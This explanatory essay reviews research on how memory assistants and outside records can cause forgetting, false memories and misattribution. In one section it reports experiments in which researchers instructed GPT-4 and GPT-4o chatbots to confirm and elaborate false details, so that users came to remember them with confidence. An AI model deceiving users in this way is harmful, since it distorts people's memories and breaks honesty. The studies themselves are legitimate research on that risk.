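Reviewing only part of what one has studied can make related material harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork demonstrated it in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (1994), with a three-stage experiment that most later studies copy. Participants first studied 48 category–example pairs, such as Fruit–Orange or Tree–Hickory, with six examples in each of eight categories. They then recalled half of the examples from half of the categories, three times each, with the category and the example's first two letters as a prompt ("Fruit–Or"). Twenty minutes later, they saw the category names and tried to recall every example they had studied.

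The practice stage divides the words into three groups. If a participant practised Orange but not Banana, Orange is a practised item and Banana is a related item, because it belongs to the same category. Hickory is a baseline item if the participant practised no trees. Participants recalled fewer related items than baseline items. They had studied both in the same way and practised neither, so the difference shows that practising Orange made Banana harder to recall.

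*Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018) explains that the cause of this forgetting is still in dispute. On the inhibition account, a person trying to recall Orange has to suppress Banana, which stays suppressed for a while. On the competition account, practice strengthens the link between Fruit and Orange, so Orange comes to mind first and blocks Banana, though the memory of Banana is unchanged. One experiment seems to favor inhibition. Practising Red–Blood made people worse at recalling Strawberry even when the prompt was Food, and a stronger link between Red and Blood shouldn't affect recall from that prompt. Other psychologists remain unconvinced, and some think the effect arises because the final test resembles the practice session more than the original study session.

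The dispute has some practical importance for memory assistants. If competition causes the forgetting, a good cue, such as a line from an old diary, should bring back a neglected memory fairly easily, whereas inhibition may make the memory harder to reach whatever the cue. Either way, the person could still reread the original note if they thought to look for it.

### An end-of-day review

Cinel and colleagues at the University of Essex wanted to know whether a phone or wearable camera could improve people's memory by showing them some of the day's pictures in the evening. Earlier studies had found that such reviews help people remember what is in the pictures, but nobody had looked at how well people remember the events left out. The team ran six experiments, all with Essex students.

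In the first experiment, 80 students toured the campus. At each of eight locations, a guide pointed out six objects and made an invented remark about each, for example that a certain printer was the most used in the library. Half the students then reviewed part of the tour on a computer. They saw photographs, each for ten seconds, of three of the six objects from each of four locations, and had to name the object aloud and recall the guide's remark. The other half browsed the internet. After an unrelated task, everyone had 30 seconds per location to write down the objects they remembered.

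The students who did the review recalled 79.8 per cent of the practised objects, 59.7 per cent of the baseline objects and 52.9 per cent of the related ones. Seeing three objects from the library made the other three harder to recall than if the library had not come up at all. Students who had browsed the internet recalled 63.5 per cent, close enough to the baseline figure for chance to explain the difference, so the review seems to have had little effect on memory for the other locations.

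The guide had chosen everything on the tour, and people may remember things differently when they choose them. In the second experiment, 40 students went on a scavenger hunt. They photographed six objects for each of eight categories, such as "something orange" or "something with stripes", and recorded a comment about each. An app hid the photographs so that nobody could look at them early. That afternoon the students reviewed half of the photographs from half of the categories. The loss for related items was about twice as large as on the tour.

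The third experiment used word lists again, in three parts with 280 students, to test what makes the effects larger or smaller. The fourth tested the lessons in another scavenger hunt with 80 students. The table gives recall for the first four experiments in per cent and the loss for related items in percentage points.

| Experiment | Practised | Baseline | Related | Loss for related items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
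| 1. Campus tour, same day | 79.8 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |
| 1. Campus tour, a week later | 65.8 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 3.7 (not significant) |
| 2. Scavenger hunt | 79.8 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 14.5 |
| 3A. Words practised three times | 77.9 | 50.0 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| 3A. Words practised six times | 86.5 | 49.0 | 40.8 | 8.2 |
| 3B. One word of six practised | 87.5 | 50.1 | 46.1 | 4.0 (not significant) |
| 3B. Three words of six practised | 78.5 | 48.6 | 42.3 | 6.3 |
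| 3B. Five words of six practised | 74.1 | 53.3 | 33.1 | 20.2 |
| 3C. Six words in each category | 71.5 | 38.5 | 35.4 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| 3C. Twelve words in each category | 58.5 | 31.1 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| 4. Hunt, one picture of six practised | 85.0 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 0.1 (not significant) |
| 4. Hunt, five pictures of six practised | 76.6 | 68.1 | 55.0 | 13.1 |

Extra repetition helped the practised words without clearly hurting the related ones. The number of different items students practised from a category mattered most. When they practised five words out of six, they recalled the remaining word only a third of the time. The same pattern appeared with photographs in the fourth experiment, where practising a single picture did no measurable harm to the others. An assistant that brings back five notes out of six may therefore harm the user's memory of the sixth more than an assistant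 that brings back only one, even though the five-note review looks much more complete.

The gains were usually larger than the losses. Cinel and colleagues put the average gain for practised items at around 25 percentage points and the average loss for related items at around 8. The reviews therefore worked well for increasing how much people remembered, but less well for keeping their memories balanced. Suppose someone has three good memories of a job and three bad ones, and an evening review covers only the good ones. At the rates from the campus tour, the person would later recall about 2.4 of the good memories and 1.6 of the bad, compared with about 1.8 of each without the review. They would remember more in total, but would recall three good memories for every two bad ones.

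About three quarters of that gap comes from strengthening the good memories and a quarter from forgetting the bad ones, whereas in the scavenger hunt the two contributed about equally. The strengthening also lasts longer. A week after the tour, students still recalled the practised objects about 22 points more often than the baseline ones, while the forgetting had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Other studies have found forgetting that persists for days, so it may not always fade this quickly. But even if a company could design a one-sided review that caused no forgetting, the review would still skew what its users remember.

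The exact numbers deserve little weight. Printers and orange objects matter far less to students than a job does to the person who holds it, and people may think about a job every day without any review.

### Letting people choose what to remember

Students in the first four experiments did not choose which items they reviewed. In the fifth, 80 students took nine photographs for each of nine categories, then looked at each set on a screen and marked three pictures they wanted to remember and three they wanted to forget. The computer randomly assigned three categories to each of three treatments. In the remembering schedule, students practised only the pictures marked "remember", six times each. In the forgetting schedule, they practised all the pictures except those marked "forget", three times each. They did not review the remaining three categories. The next table shows the percentage of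 pictures they later recalled.

| Treatment | Marked "remember" | Unmarked | Marked "forget" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering schedule | 77.1 | 44.6 | 39.4 |
| Forgetting schedule | 65.9 | 61.4 | 35.7 |
| No review | 60.4 | 47.9 | 47.1 |

Students better recalled the pictures they marked "remember" even when no review followed, perhaps because they picked their most memorable pictures. Marking a picture "forget" did not affect recall by itself. The schedules had larger effects, raising recall of the chosen pictures to 77.1 per cent and lowering recall of the unwanted ones to 35.7 per cent. However, the remembering schedule lowered recall of the unwanted pictures almost as much as the forgetting schedule did. A person who asked an assistant only to help them remember their favorite moments of a holiday could therefore end up remembering the rest of it less well.

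The sixth experiment, with 40 students, repeated the fifth with a different memory test. In the earlier tests, students might have written down the practised items first, which could have interfered with their recall of the others. This time the computer prompted students for each picture separately, in random order, with the first two letters of its name. The overall pattern held. Students recalled 68.9 per cent of the wanted pictures after the remembering schedule and 36.7 per cent of the unwanted ones after the forgetting schedule, compared with 50.6 per cent of unmarked pictures that they had not reviewed.

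That last comparison may overstate the effect of the forgetting schedule, though, because the unwanted pictures may have been duller to begin with. Students recalled 43.3 per cent of the unwanted pictures when they reviewed nothing from the category, which was 6.6 points more than under the forgetting schedule, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the fifth experiment, the same comparison showed a significant loss of 11.4 points. Deliberate forgetting of this kind probably works, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for deliberate remembering.

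Control over the review matters for epistemic autonomy. The students saw all nine pictures before choosing, so they knew what they were giving up. An assistant that learns a user's preferences and builds the review by itself gives the user no chance to see all the options first. Cinel and colleagues foresee such systems but think people would probably benefit from some control over the choice.

Choosing to forget is risky even when the choice is fully informed. Someone who marks every quarrel with their partner "forget" may feel better but later struggle to work out why they once thought about leaving. The review helps them forget but doesn't help them answer that later question, though both aims are their own. Keeping the original notes reduces this risk considerably.

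### Reminders that ask for no effort

Most reminders from today's assistants give the user the old fact to read instead of asking the user to recall it. Such reminders may be less likely to cause forgetting. Cinel and colleagues cite experiments in which participants saw the studied words again, without having to retrieve them, and did not forget the related words. One explanation is that Banana interferes only when a person is trying to recall Orange. In the team's own campus tour and scavenger hunts, though not with the word lists, students had to recall a comment as well as the name of each object. The team's later laboratory research suggests that this extra effort may be necessary to cause forgetting with some kinds of material.

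If that is right, telling a user "In March you wrote that the commute was wearing you down" should harm related memories less than asking "What did you say about the commute in March?" But the question would strengthen the memory of the commute more, since people generally remember something better after retrieving it than after rereading it. Designers of memory assistants may therefore have to choose between strengthening one memory and protecting related ones. When an assistant uses a stored memory in an answer without mentioning it, the user neither sees nor retrieves that memory, so it isn't obvious how this sort of forgetting would start.

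Passive reminders may also cause forgetting. *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations* (Maxcey, Joykutty and Megla, 2021) describes a version of the effect that needs no recall. People look at pictures of everyday objects, such as several lamps and several vases, and later judge whether they have seen particular lamps before. Judging some of the lamps makes them worse at recognizing the others. A user who reads a reminder and thinks "yes, I remember writing that" is making a similar judgement. Maxcey and colleagues also report that people forget even when they know about the effect and try to resist it, which suggests that a warning label on an assistant's reminders would not help much.

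Maxcey and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment in which each person studied pictures of 180 objects, sorting the pictures by how easily people remembered them without any practice. Judging one picture caused the most forgetting of related pictures when those were highly memorable, but improved memory for the least memorable ones. None of the five theories they compared could explain all the results. If the pattern carries over to personal memories, a reminder about an old job might revive some faint memories of it while weakening the vivid ones that the assistant left out. It may well not carry over, because the experiment used pictures of lamps and chairs.

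People also seem to forget less when they have connected their memories to one another, as Anderson and a colleague found in 1999 with word pairs. Events from a person's life often belong to a single story, which may protect them somewhat from being forgotten. An assistant could perhaps strengthen this protection by presenting a bad week at work together with the good month that followed, instead of listing them separately.

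### Forgetting along with a speaker

An assistant that talks about the past is also rather like a friend who reminisces. Alexandru Cuc, Jonathan Koppel and William Hirst (2007) added a listener to the standard experiment. Two people studied the same word pairs, then one recalled some of them aloud while the other listened. Listeners asked to check the speaker's accuracy later forgot the related words, just as the speakers did, but listeners who paid attention only to how smoothly the speaker talked did not. This is probably because checking accuracy involves silently recalling the same items. Cuc and colleagues found the same effect with stories and in free conversation.

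The effect also occurs with memories that people feel sure they will never lose. In *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* (2009), Alin Coman, David Manier and William Hirst asked people about the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Participants then went over some of their answers, either in a structured interview or with another participant. Afterwards, both speakers and listeners were slower to recognize related memories that nobody had mentioned, even though each person had their own memories of that day. However, the effect appeared in response times, so participants had not lost these memories but took longer to recognize them.

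*Forgetting Our Personal Past* (Stone, Barnier and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiments closest to a conversation about one's own life. Participants described events from their lives in response to cue words such as "happy" or "horrified". On the second day, each pair studied one person's memories. In the first two experiments, the speaker recalled half of the memories for half of the cues, while the listener rated how much each memory mattered to their own identity. Ten minutes later, each person tried alone to list the memories for every cue. In the third and fourth experiments, the pair talked about the memories for as long as they liked, which was about five minutes for the strangers in the third.

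In the first experiment, which used 48 strangers, listeners recalled 74 per cent of the memories the speaker had practised, 61 per cent of the baseline memories and 35 per cent of the related ones. Listeners in the second experiment, which used 20 couples, had almost identical scores (76, 62 and 36 per cent). In free conversation the figures were 66, 55 and 24 per cent for strangers and 78, 66 and 36 per cent for couples. Across the four experiments, listeners' recall of related memories was 26 to 31 percentage points below baseline, several times the average loss at Essex. The size of the loss did not depend on whether the memories were happy or unhappy, or on how long a couple had been together.

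These numbers are striking but need careful interpretation. The final test gave people one minute per cue to list memories they had studied about an hour earlier, so someone who left out the day they got lost on a mountain had not necessarily forgotten it. The cues also grouped events that had little in common apart from a feeling, which may have made the memories easier to separate than two arguments about the same move. And people who talk freely choose what to mention, so the unmentioned memories could have been weaker from the start. Stone and colleagues found no sign of this in the order in which participants had first produced the memories.

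All these experiments used human speakers. Researchers apparently haven't yet repeated them with an AI speaker, and the result is hard to predict. A user who trusts an assistant completely may not bother to recall along with it. Stone and colleagues thought that trust might protect couples in this way, but the couples in their study forgot as much as the strangers did. If users do recall along, the finding about accuracy suggests that careful users, who compare the assistant's account with their own memory, may forget more of what the account leaves out. Careless users avoid this, but they don't check the account at all. Careful users would do better to look at the notes that the assistant did not mention, which would also strengthen their memory of those notes.

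### Chatbots that plant false details

The reminders discussed so far were all true, but Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists have shown since the 1970s that false ones can change memories too. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on which verb the question used, such as "hit" or "contacted". Loftus later joined a team at the MIT Media Lab that tested whether a chatbot could influence memories in a similar way.

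In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group of 50 answered no questions afterwards. A second group filled in a survey with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which included a false detail. One was about a security camera at the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and often to elaborate on them. It told one person who accepted that there was a car that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces.

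Everyone then answered questions about the video, and most answered them again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people accepted.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The top figure, 36.4 per cent, is the average share of false details that people in that group accepted (1.8 out of five), not the share of people the chatbot misled. Putting the survey's questions into a chat window made no significant difference, so people did not accept more false details simply because they were using a chatbot. The chatbot's feedback raised the figure. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one.

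People in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had answered no questions, and they were still more confident a week later. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. People therefore couldn't have relied on how certain they felt to tell which memories the chatbot had changed.

Chan and colleagues emphasize that false memories in the chatbot group held steady over the week. But they became more common in the survey group, and the difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the survey fell from 14.8 points to 7.6. The chatbot may have produced some false memories on the first day that the survey alone would have produced within a week. By then, people in the survey group had come to accept many of the false details, perhaps because they confused what they had seen with what the questions had suggested.

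A follow-up study compared chatbot conversations with AI summaries, which are closer to what memory assistants produce. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people a short article to read. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the article was about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. There were five groups of 36 people. After reading the article, one group did nothing further, two read an honest or a misleading AI summary of it, and two discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. All participants were then shown 15 points, ten from the article and five false, and said whether each had appeared in it.

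People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. They were also less confident about the true points than people in the honest groups, a difference that did not appear in the robbery experiment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. An experiment with 36 people per group could easily miss a modest effect. Still, the comparison suggests that a false line in a stored summary is less dangerous when someone only reads it than when an assistant works it into a conversation and defends it.

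Altered pictures can have a similar effect. In another experiment from the same laboratory, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw them again in one of four forms: unchanged, edited by AI, turned into AI-generated videos, or both edited and turned into videos. The edited videos led to about twice as many false memories as the unchanged photographs. People who saw the edited videos were also the most confident in their false memories, but only 1.19 times as confident as the control group, according to the MIT Media Lab. Photo services that animate or "improve" old family pictures routinely make similar changes, though usually without changing who was there or what happened.

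### Ordinary mistakes

Researchers planted the errors in these experiments on purpose. They chose details that people could plausibly have missed, and in the robbery experiment they had the chatbot insist on them. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do to someone's memory when instructed to, but not how often a memory assistant does it by accident. Ordinary errors are untargeted. The system might merge two conversations, attribute a friend's opinion to the user, or leave out a qualification, as when "I'm fed up with this job today" becomes "User is unhappy at work". Many of these errors will concern things the user knows well, so the user will notice them.

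The staged events may also have made people easier to mislead. Participants had no personal stake in the robbery or in Thai elections, and they could not look anything up. People know their own lives much better than a video they have watched once, but they can still be misled about them. In an experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, researchers led a quarter of the participants to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, which had never happened. A larger replication reached 35 per cent. A combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 people, found false memories in 30.4 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 46.1 per cent when the suggestion included details about the person, asked them to imagine the event and came without a photograph.

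Researchers in those studies tried hard to convince people of an event that never happened, which a memory assistant normally does not set out to do. But the assistant has many details about the user, and it may bring up an event months later, when the user's own memory of it has faded. A wrong summary could then be the most detailed account available. The chatbot experiments lasted a week at most, so they cannot show the effect of small errors repeated in slightly different words over a year.

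An ordinary mistake could also be about who said something. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which 184 adults came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI chatbot. In a later session, they had to say whether each idea was theirs alone and whether its wording was. Most of them used AI tools at least several times a week, but they often misremembered, especially when the idea had come from them and the wording from the chatbot, or the reverse. An assistant's stored memories also mix the two, because the assistant puts what the user said into its own words. A user who reads "You decided that the commute wasn't worth it" may later remember having decided this, when they had only complained about a late train.

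## Experiments on relying on outside memory

An outside record can affect memory before anyone rereads it. Someone who expects to find a fact in their notes may put less effort into learning it, and will then remember less to check the notes against. Psychologists study this as part of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note or reminder, to reduce the mental work of a task.

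In most of these experiments, people type lists of words into a computer file and later try to recall them with or without the file. The file returns everything in its original order, while a memory assistant selects and rewrites what it returns. The results are therefore better evidence of how relying on a record affects people than of how curation affects them. The main exception is a series of experiments in which researchers secretly changed the file.

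### Keeping a copy or handing it over

A person who enters a dentist's appointment in a calendar may still think about it during the week, or may forget it until the phone buzzes. Psychologists at the University of Waterloo, led by Evan Risko, call it duplicative offloading when the person also keeps a copy in their head, and substitutive offloading when the outside record is the only copy. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, compare the two to backing up a file to the cloud and moving it there to free up space.

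People who trust a record should be more likely to rely on it instead of memorizing, because memorizing takes effort and a reliable record makes that effort seem pointless. Suppose that memorizing an appointment would give someone a 60 per cent chance of remembering it unaided. If their calendar works only half the time, memorizing raises their chance of turning up by 30 percentage points, since it helps only when the calendar fails. If the calendar works 99 times out of 100, memorizing adds only 0.6 of a percentage point.

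People who remember a fact themselves can notice when an outside record of it is wrong or incomplete. Comparing memory with a record only by whether the person can get the fact back misses this benefit. The benefit matters little for a dentist's appointment, and leaving that to a calendar is clearly sensible. It matters a good deal when an assistant summarizes someone's reasons for taking a job.

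### The "Google effect" and its replications

The best-known work on this subject is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, which reported four experiments. In one, people read trivia statements and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than they remembered the statement itself.

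Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get the unbalance right* that these findings have a mixed replication record. The two failed replications they cite, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2018 and Guido Hesselmann in 2020, both repeated a different experiment in the 2011 paper. In that experiment, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the color of computer-related words, supposedly because the questions had made them think of computers. The failed replications cast doubt on the idea that people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something, but provide little evidence about whether people forget what they save.

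The saving experiment has held up better, though Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they had reason to believe that saving worked. The effort explanation predicts this result, which also means that the popular version of the Google effect, in which people forget whatever they can look up, goes well beyond the evidence.

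### When the expected record is missing

*Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022) tests the effect of trust more directly, with an experiment run twice online, first with 90 participants and then with 110. For each list, participants saw 20 words one at a time, typed each word, and moved on when they were ready. During the memory tests for the first three lists, they could consult what they had typed, and they got almost everything right. On the fourth test, nobody could consult the list. The researchers had warned half of the participants about this before they started studying, and had let the other half expect to have the list as usual.

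Both groups typed the same kind of list and took the same unaided test, so the only planned difference was whether they expected to have the list during the test. Those who expected to have it remembered less. They had also spent less time on the words and were less likely to report using a memory strategy. However, much of the difference in recall remained after Kelly and Risko accounted for study time and strategies, so reduced effort cannot fully explain it. Unexpectedly losing the list may also disrupt recall itself.

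People who expect to have an outside record usually do much worse when they have to recall words without it. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025) found only a small loss for recognition in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, which reports five experiments in which people judged whether words were old or new. Users of a memory assistant only have to recognize a stored memory to check it when the assistant shows it to them, but they have to recall a memory without a cue to notice that the assistant has left it out. If the same pattern holds for personal memories, users who rely heavily on an assistant could remain fairly good at rejecting false notes while becoming poor at spotting missing ones.

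Other results on recognition are less reassuring. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, gave students a list of 48 words in random order from eight categories, such as fruit. They ran the experiment once over Zoom and once in a laboratory, with 40 students each time. In the first run, students who knew they would have no list later recognized 85 per cent of the words and wrongly accepted 11 per cent of new ones. Those who had relied on having the list recognized 68 per cent and wrongly accepted 20 per cent. The second run gave almost the same figures. The new words came from the same eight categories, which probably made them harder to reject than unrelated words.

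Magen and Tomer-Offen mainly wanted to know whether people remember how items belong together. Students who had trusted the list recalled words from fewer categories, and they were less likely to recall words from the same category one after another. They had lost some of the list's structure as well as individual words. A person's notes about a job also have a structure. For example, a complaint may belong with the reorganization that caused it. Someone who relies entirely on an assistant to keep track of these notes may later struggle to work out which note explains which, though nobody has tested this with personal notes.

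Earlier experiments had suggested that people still remember the general theme of what they store. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, used lists of words that were all related to one word not on the list. People who expected to have their lists when tested recalled fewer of the real words and were more likely to falsely recall the missing one. They seem to have kept the gist but lost the details that would have ruled out the missing word. Magen and Tomer-Offen think their results may differ because they used longer lists with several categories, which they argue are closer to what people store in everyday life.

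People who rely on a record remember less of it, but they can avoid much of this loss if they intend to learn. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments, each with 172 students, who copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another and could see only one window at a time. When the original took two seconds to reopen, students memorized more at each look. They copied less efficiently but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test. In the last experiment, some students had to rely on the original as much as possible but knew that a memory test was coming, and they avoided almost all of the loss. Relying on a record therefore removes a reason to learn, but people can still learn if they have another reason.

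### Dupre and Ball's trusted reminders

An assistant's reminders are often about things to do rather than facts to recall. People tend to keep unfinished intentions in mind, so psychologists had some reason to expect that they would still remember them even with a good reminder. Dupre and Ball tested this with 320 students at the University of Texas at Arlington.

The students' main task was to judge whether strings of letters were real words. They also learned four word pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. If a target word such as DUNE appeared during the main task, they had to press the space bar and type its partner, MANOR. Before any targets appeared, the students completed a long stretch of ordinary trials, with four pauses to report whether they were thinking about the main task, the word pairs or something else. When students had reminders, they saw the pairs in yellow at the top of the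 screen while the targets were appearing.

Everyone did this twice, with new pairs the second time. In the first session, the researchers promised reminders to two of the three groups and always provided them, so that these students would learn to trust the reminders. Before the second session, they told one of these groups that the chance of reminders was 100 per cent and the other that it was 50 per cent. The third group never heard about reminders. The researchers then showed the reminders to about half of the students expecting them and withheld them from the rest.

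The table gives the results for the second session. Accuracy is the share of the four targets that students both noticed and answered correctly. The first column has a range because Dupre and Ball report results separately for each half of the students, although at that point nobody knew whether the reminders would appear.

| Promised chance of reminders | Share of reported thoughts about the pairs | Accuracy with reminders | Accuracy without reminders |
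|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 50 per cent | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| None promised | 0.36 to 0.45 | n/a | 0.24 and 0.29 |

When reminders that students fully trusted failed to appear, the students scored 0.15, against 0.29 for the comparison group that had never been promised any. Trusting the reminders seems to have left them worse off than if they had never had reminders. With four targets each, the gap is a little over half a word per person.

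The statistical evidence for that gap is weak. Dupre and Ball report a p value of .045, just under the usual threshold of .05. They say they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p value by the number of comparisons, here three. That would give about .051, just over the threshold, but the printed values fit Tukey's correction, which is slightly more lenient. A result that depends on the choice between two standard corrections shouldn't carry much weight. The Bayes factor was 2.78, meaning the data were 2.78 times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. Dupre and Ball treat anything between 1 and 3 as equivocal and call the effect "suggestive rather than definitive".

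Another reason for caution is that the two groups in the table that had no reminders in either session scored 0.24 and 0.29 after identical treatment, so chance alone can produce a gap of 0.05 here. Students who had been promised reminders with certainty also did not do significantly worse without them than students who had been promised a 50 per cent chance. The experiment is a reason to look for such a harm in larger studies, but it has not established one.

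The evidence about what people were thinking is much stronger. Students who fully trusted the reminders thought about the pairs less than either of the other groups, with Bayes factors above 100 in both comparisons. They mostly thought about the main task instead, which presumably benefited them. The difference did not appear in the first session, even though the reminders worked perfectly then. Dupre and Ball suggest that people needed to experience reliable reminders before they stopped rehearsing. This is probably part of the explanation, but more than half of the gap's growth came from the students without reminders, who thought about the pairs more in the second session than in the first.

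Even if the cost is real, the benefit is several times larger. Reminders raised accuracy from about a quarter to about three quarters. Taking the figures at face value, if fully trusted reminders appear a fraction *q* of the time, average accuracy is:

0.76*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 0.29 whenever *q* is above about 0.23. A person who trusted the reminders completely would therefore do better than someone who never had any, as long as the reminders appeared at least one time in four. The calculation treats every missed intention as equally serious, which would be wrong for someone taking heart medication. It also assumes that people keep trusting reminders that mostly fail.

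Students in the experiment could see that the yellow words were missing, but when an AI assistant decides a reminder isn't worth sending, nothing on the screen shows the user that it was left out.

### Changing someone's own list

*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiments closest to the case of an assistant that alters the records people revisit. People heard a list of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. When the file came back, they used it to write down the words they had heard. They did this four times. The fourth time, while they were counting, a researcher at another computer added a word to the file.

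In the first experiment, all 72 participants copied out the added word, but 19 of them gave it a confidence rating of zero, so fewer than 72 were fooled. People were on average 79 per cent confident that they had heard the word when it was in the middle of the list, but only 46 per cent confident when it was at the top. Few mentioned anything odd when asked open questions afterwards. The researchers then said that they might have added a word and asked people to pick it out. Of those with the word in the middle, 28 per cent chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those with the word at the top.

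In the third experiment, 120 participants judged whether they had heard each word instead of copying the words, so they could reject the added word without leaving a gap on their page. With the file in front of them, 78 per cent still said they had heard the added word.

Risko and colleagues also tested whether participants had come to remember the added word themselves. In the second and third experiments, participants took a surprise test without the file. The table shows how often they said each kind of word had been on the last list.

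| Kind of word | Experiment 2 (40 people) | Experiment 3 (120 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Really on the last list | 66% | 70% |
| Added by the researchers | 60% | 48% |
| On the list before | 40% | 35% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

People accepted the added word far more often than a new one, but some familiarity was expected because they had just read the added word in their own file. Words from the previous list are a fairer comparison, because people had seen those too and only had to remember where. People still accepted the added word more often than these, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The false memories therefore came partly from confusion about where people had seen the word, much like the confusion over who had written what in *The AI Memory Gap*.

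The same laboratory repeated the finding and looked for ways to protect people. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, added a word to people's lists, told them which word it was, and then added another to the next list. In an experiment with 32 students, acceptance of the added word fell from 94 per cent the first time to 72 per cent the second. In an online experiment, 80 people were told about the first added word and 80 were not. Participants typed only the words they believed they had seen, which reduced the problem of people copying the whole file out of habit. Among those who were told, 78 per cent included the first added word and 41 per cent included the second. Among those who were not, the share fell only from 65 to 58 per cent.

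After the notice, people still included about nine in ten of the real words, so it did not make them suspicious of everything. This is encouraging, because a warning that made users distrust true and false notes alike would be of little use. But these participants had just seen proof that somebody had changed their list, and two in five still accepted the next added word. A line at the bottom of a chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes is a much weaker warning.

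Expecting to do without the list also helped. In a third experiment, with 160 people, Pereira and colleagues told half of them that they would not have their list for the last test, and then gave it to them anyway. In this group, 44 per cent included the added word, compared with 66 per cent of those who had expected to have the list all along. When asked to pick out the added word, 75 per cent chose correctly, compared with 54 per cent of the other group. Those who had memorised the list, or tried to, had something to compare it with. The list's unexpected return may also have made them suspicious.

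These participants saw the altered list within about a minute of typing it. A user reading a note from last spring probably remembers even less to check it against, though an added claim about the user's marriage would stand out more than an added word in a list. An assistant's rewriting also makes additions harder to notice by their style. Someone rereading their own diary may notice a sentence that doesn't sound like them, but someone reading a summary expects the wording to be unfamiliar.

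All of these experiments added words and none of them took any away, although omission is the more ordinary result of curation.

### What people gain from outside memory

People use outside records because the records help them remember, and they tend to use them sensibly when the choice is theirs. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, asked people to learn 40 word pairs at a time and let them save up to half on a computer. People mostly saved the hard pairs. On some questions in the later test, they could answer alone or give up three points for a hint, which appeared only if they had saved the pair. They remembered more when they could ask for hints, and they tended to ask when they lacked confidence in their own memory.

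A right answer earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20, and taking a hint deducted three. Because being right instead of wrong made a difference of 40 points, a hint raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a right answer by more than 7.5 percentage points (3/40). To decide well, people needed only a rough idea of how likely they were to remember by themselves and how much the hint would help. Users make this decision themselves when they request surfacing, but an assistant that surfaces information unrequested makes it for them, usually without knowing what they would have remembered anyway.

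Outside records help most when there is a lot to remember. *Offloading items from memory* found that college students benefited from an outside record when they had more items to remember than short-term memory can hold. However, students with worse memories did not use the record more often, so the people who could gain most may not be the ones who use it.

Saving something can also help people learn the next thing. In three experiments from 2015, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study one file and then another. People remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first, probably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind and it interfered less. Pereira and colleagues report that this benefit disappeared when people had found saving unreliable. When people trust that something is saved, they stop memorizing it and can learn something else more easily.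 A user who knows that an assistant has kept last year's notes about a house move may find it easier to think about this year's move, though Storm and Stone tested word lists, not decisions.

The case for outside memory is even stronger for people with memory impairments. In 2001, Barbara Wilson and colleagues reported a randomized trial of a pager that reminded people to take medicine, keep appointments and do other everyday tasks. Most of the 143 participants had brain injuries. More than 80 per cent of those who finished the trial managed their tasks significantly better with the pager. Most of them were still doing better seven weeks after giving it back, so they had not become dependent on it. The reminders may have helped them build routines that no longer needed a prompt.

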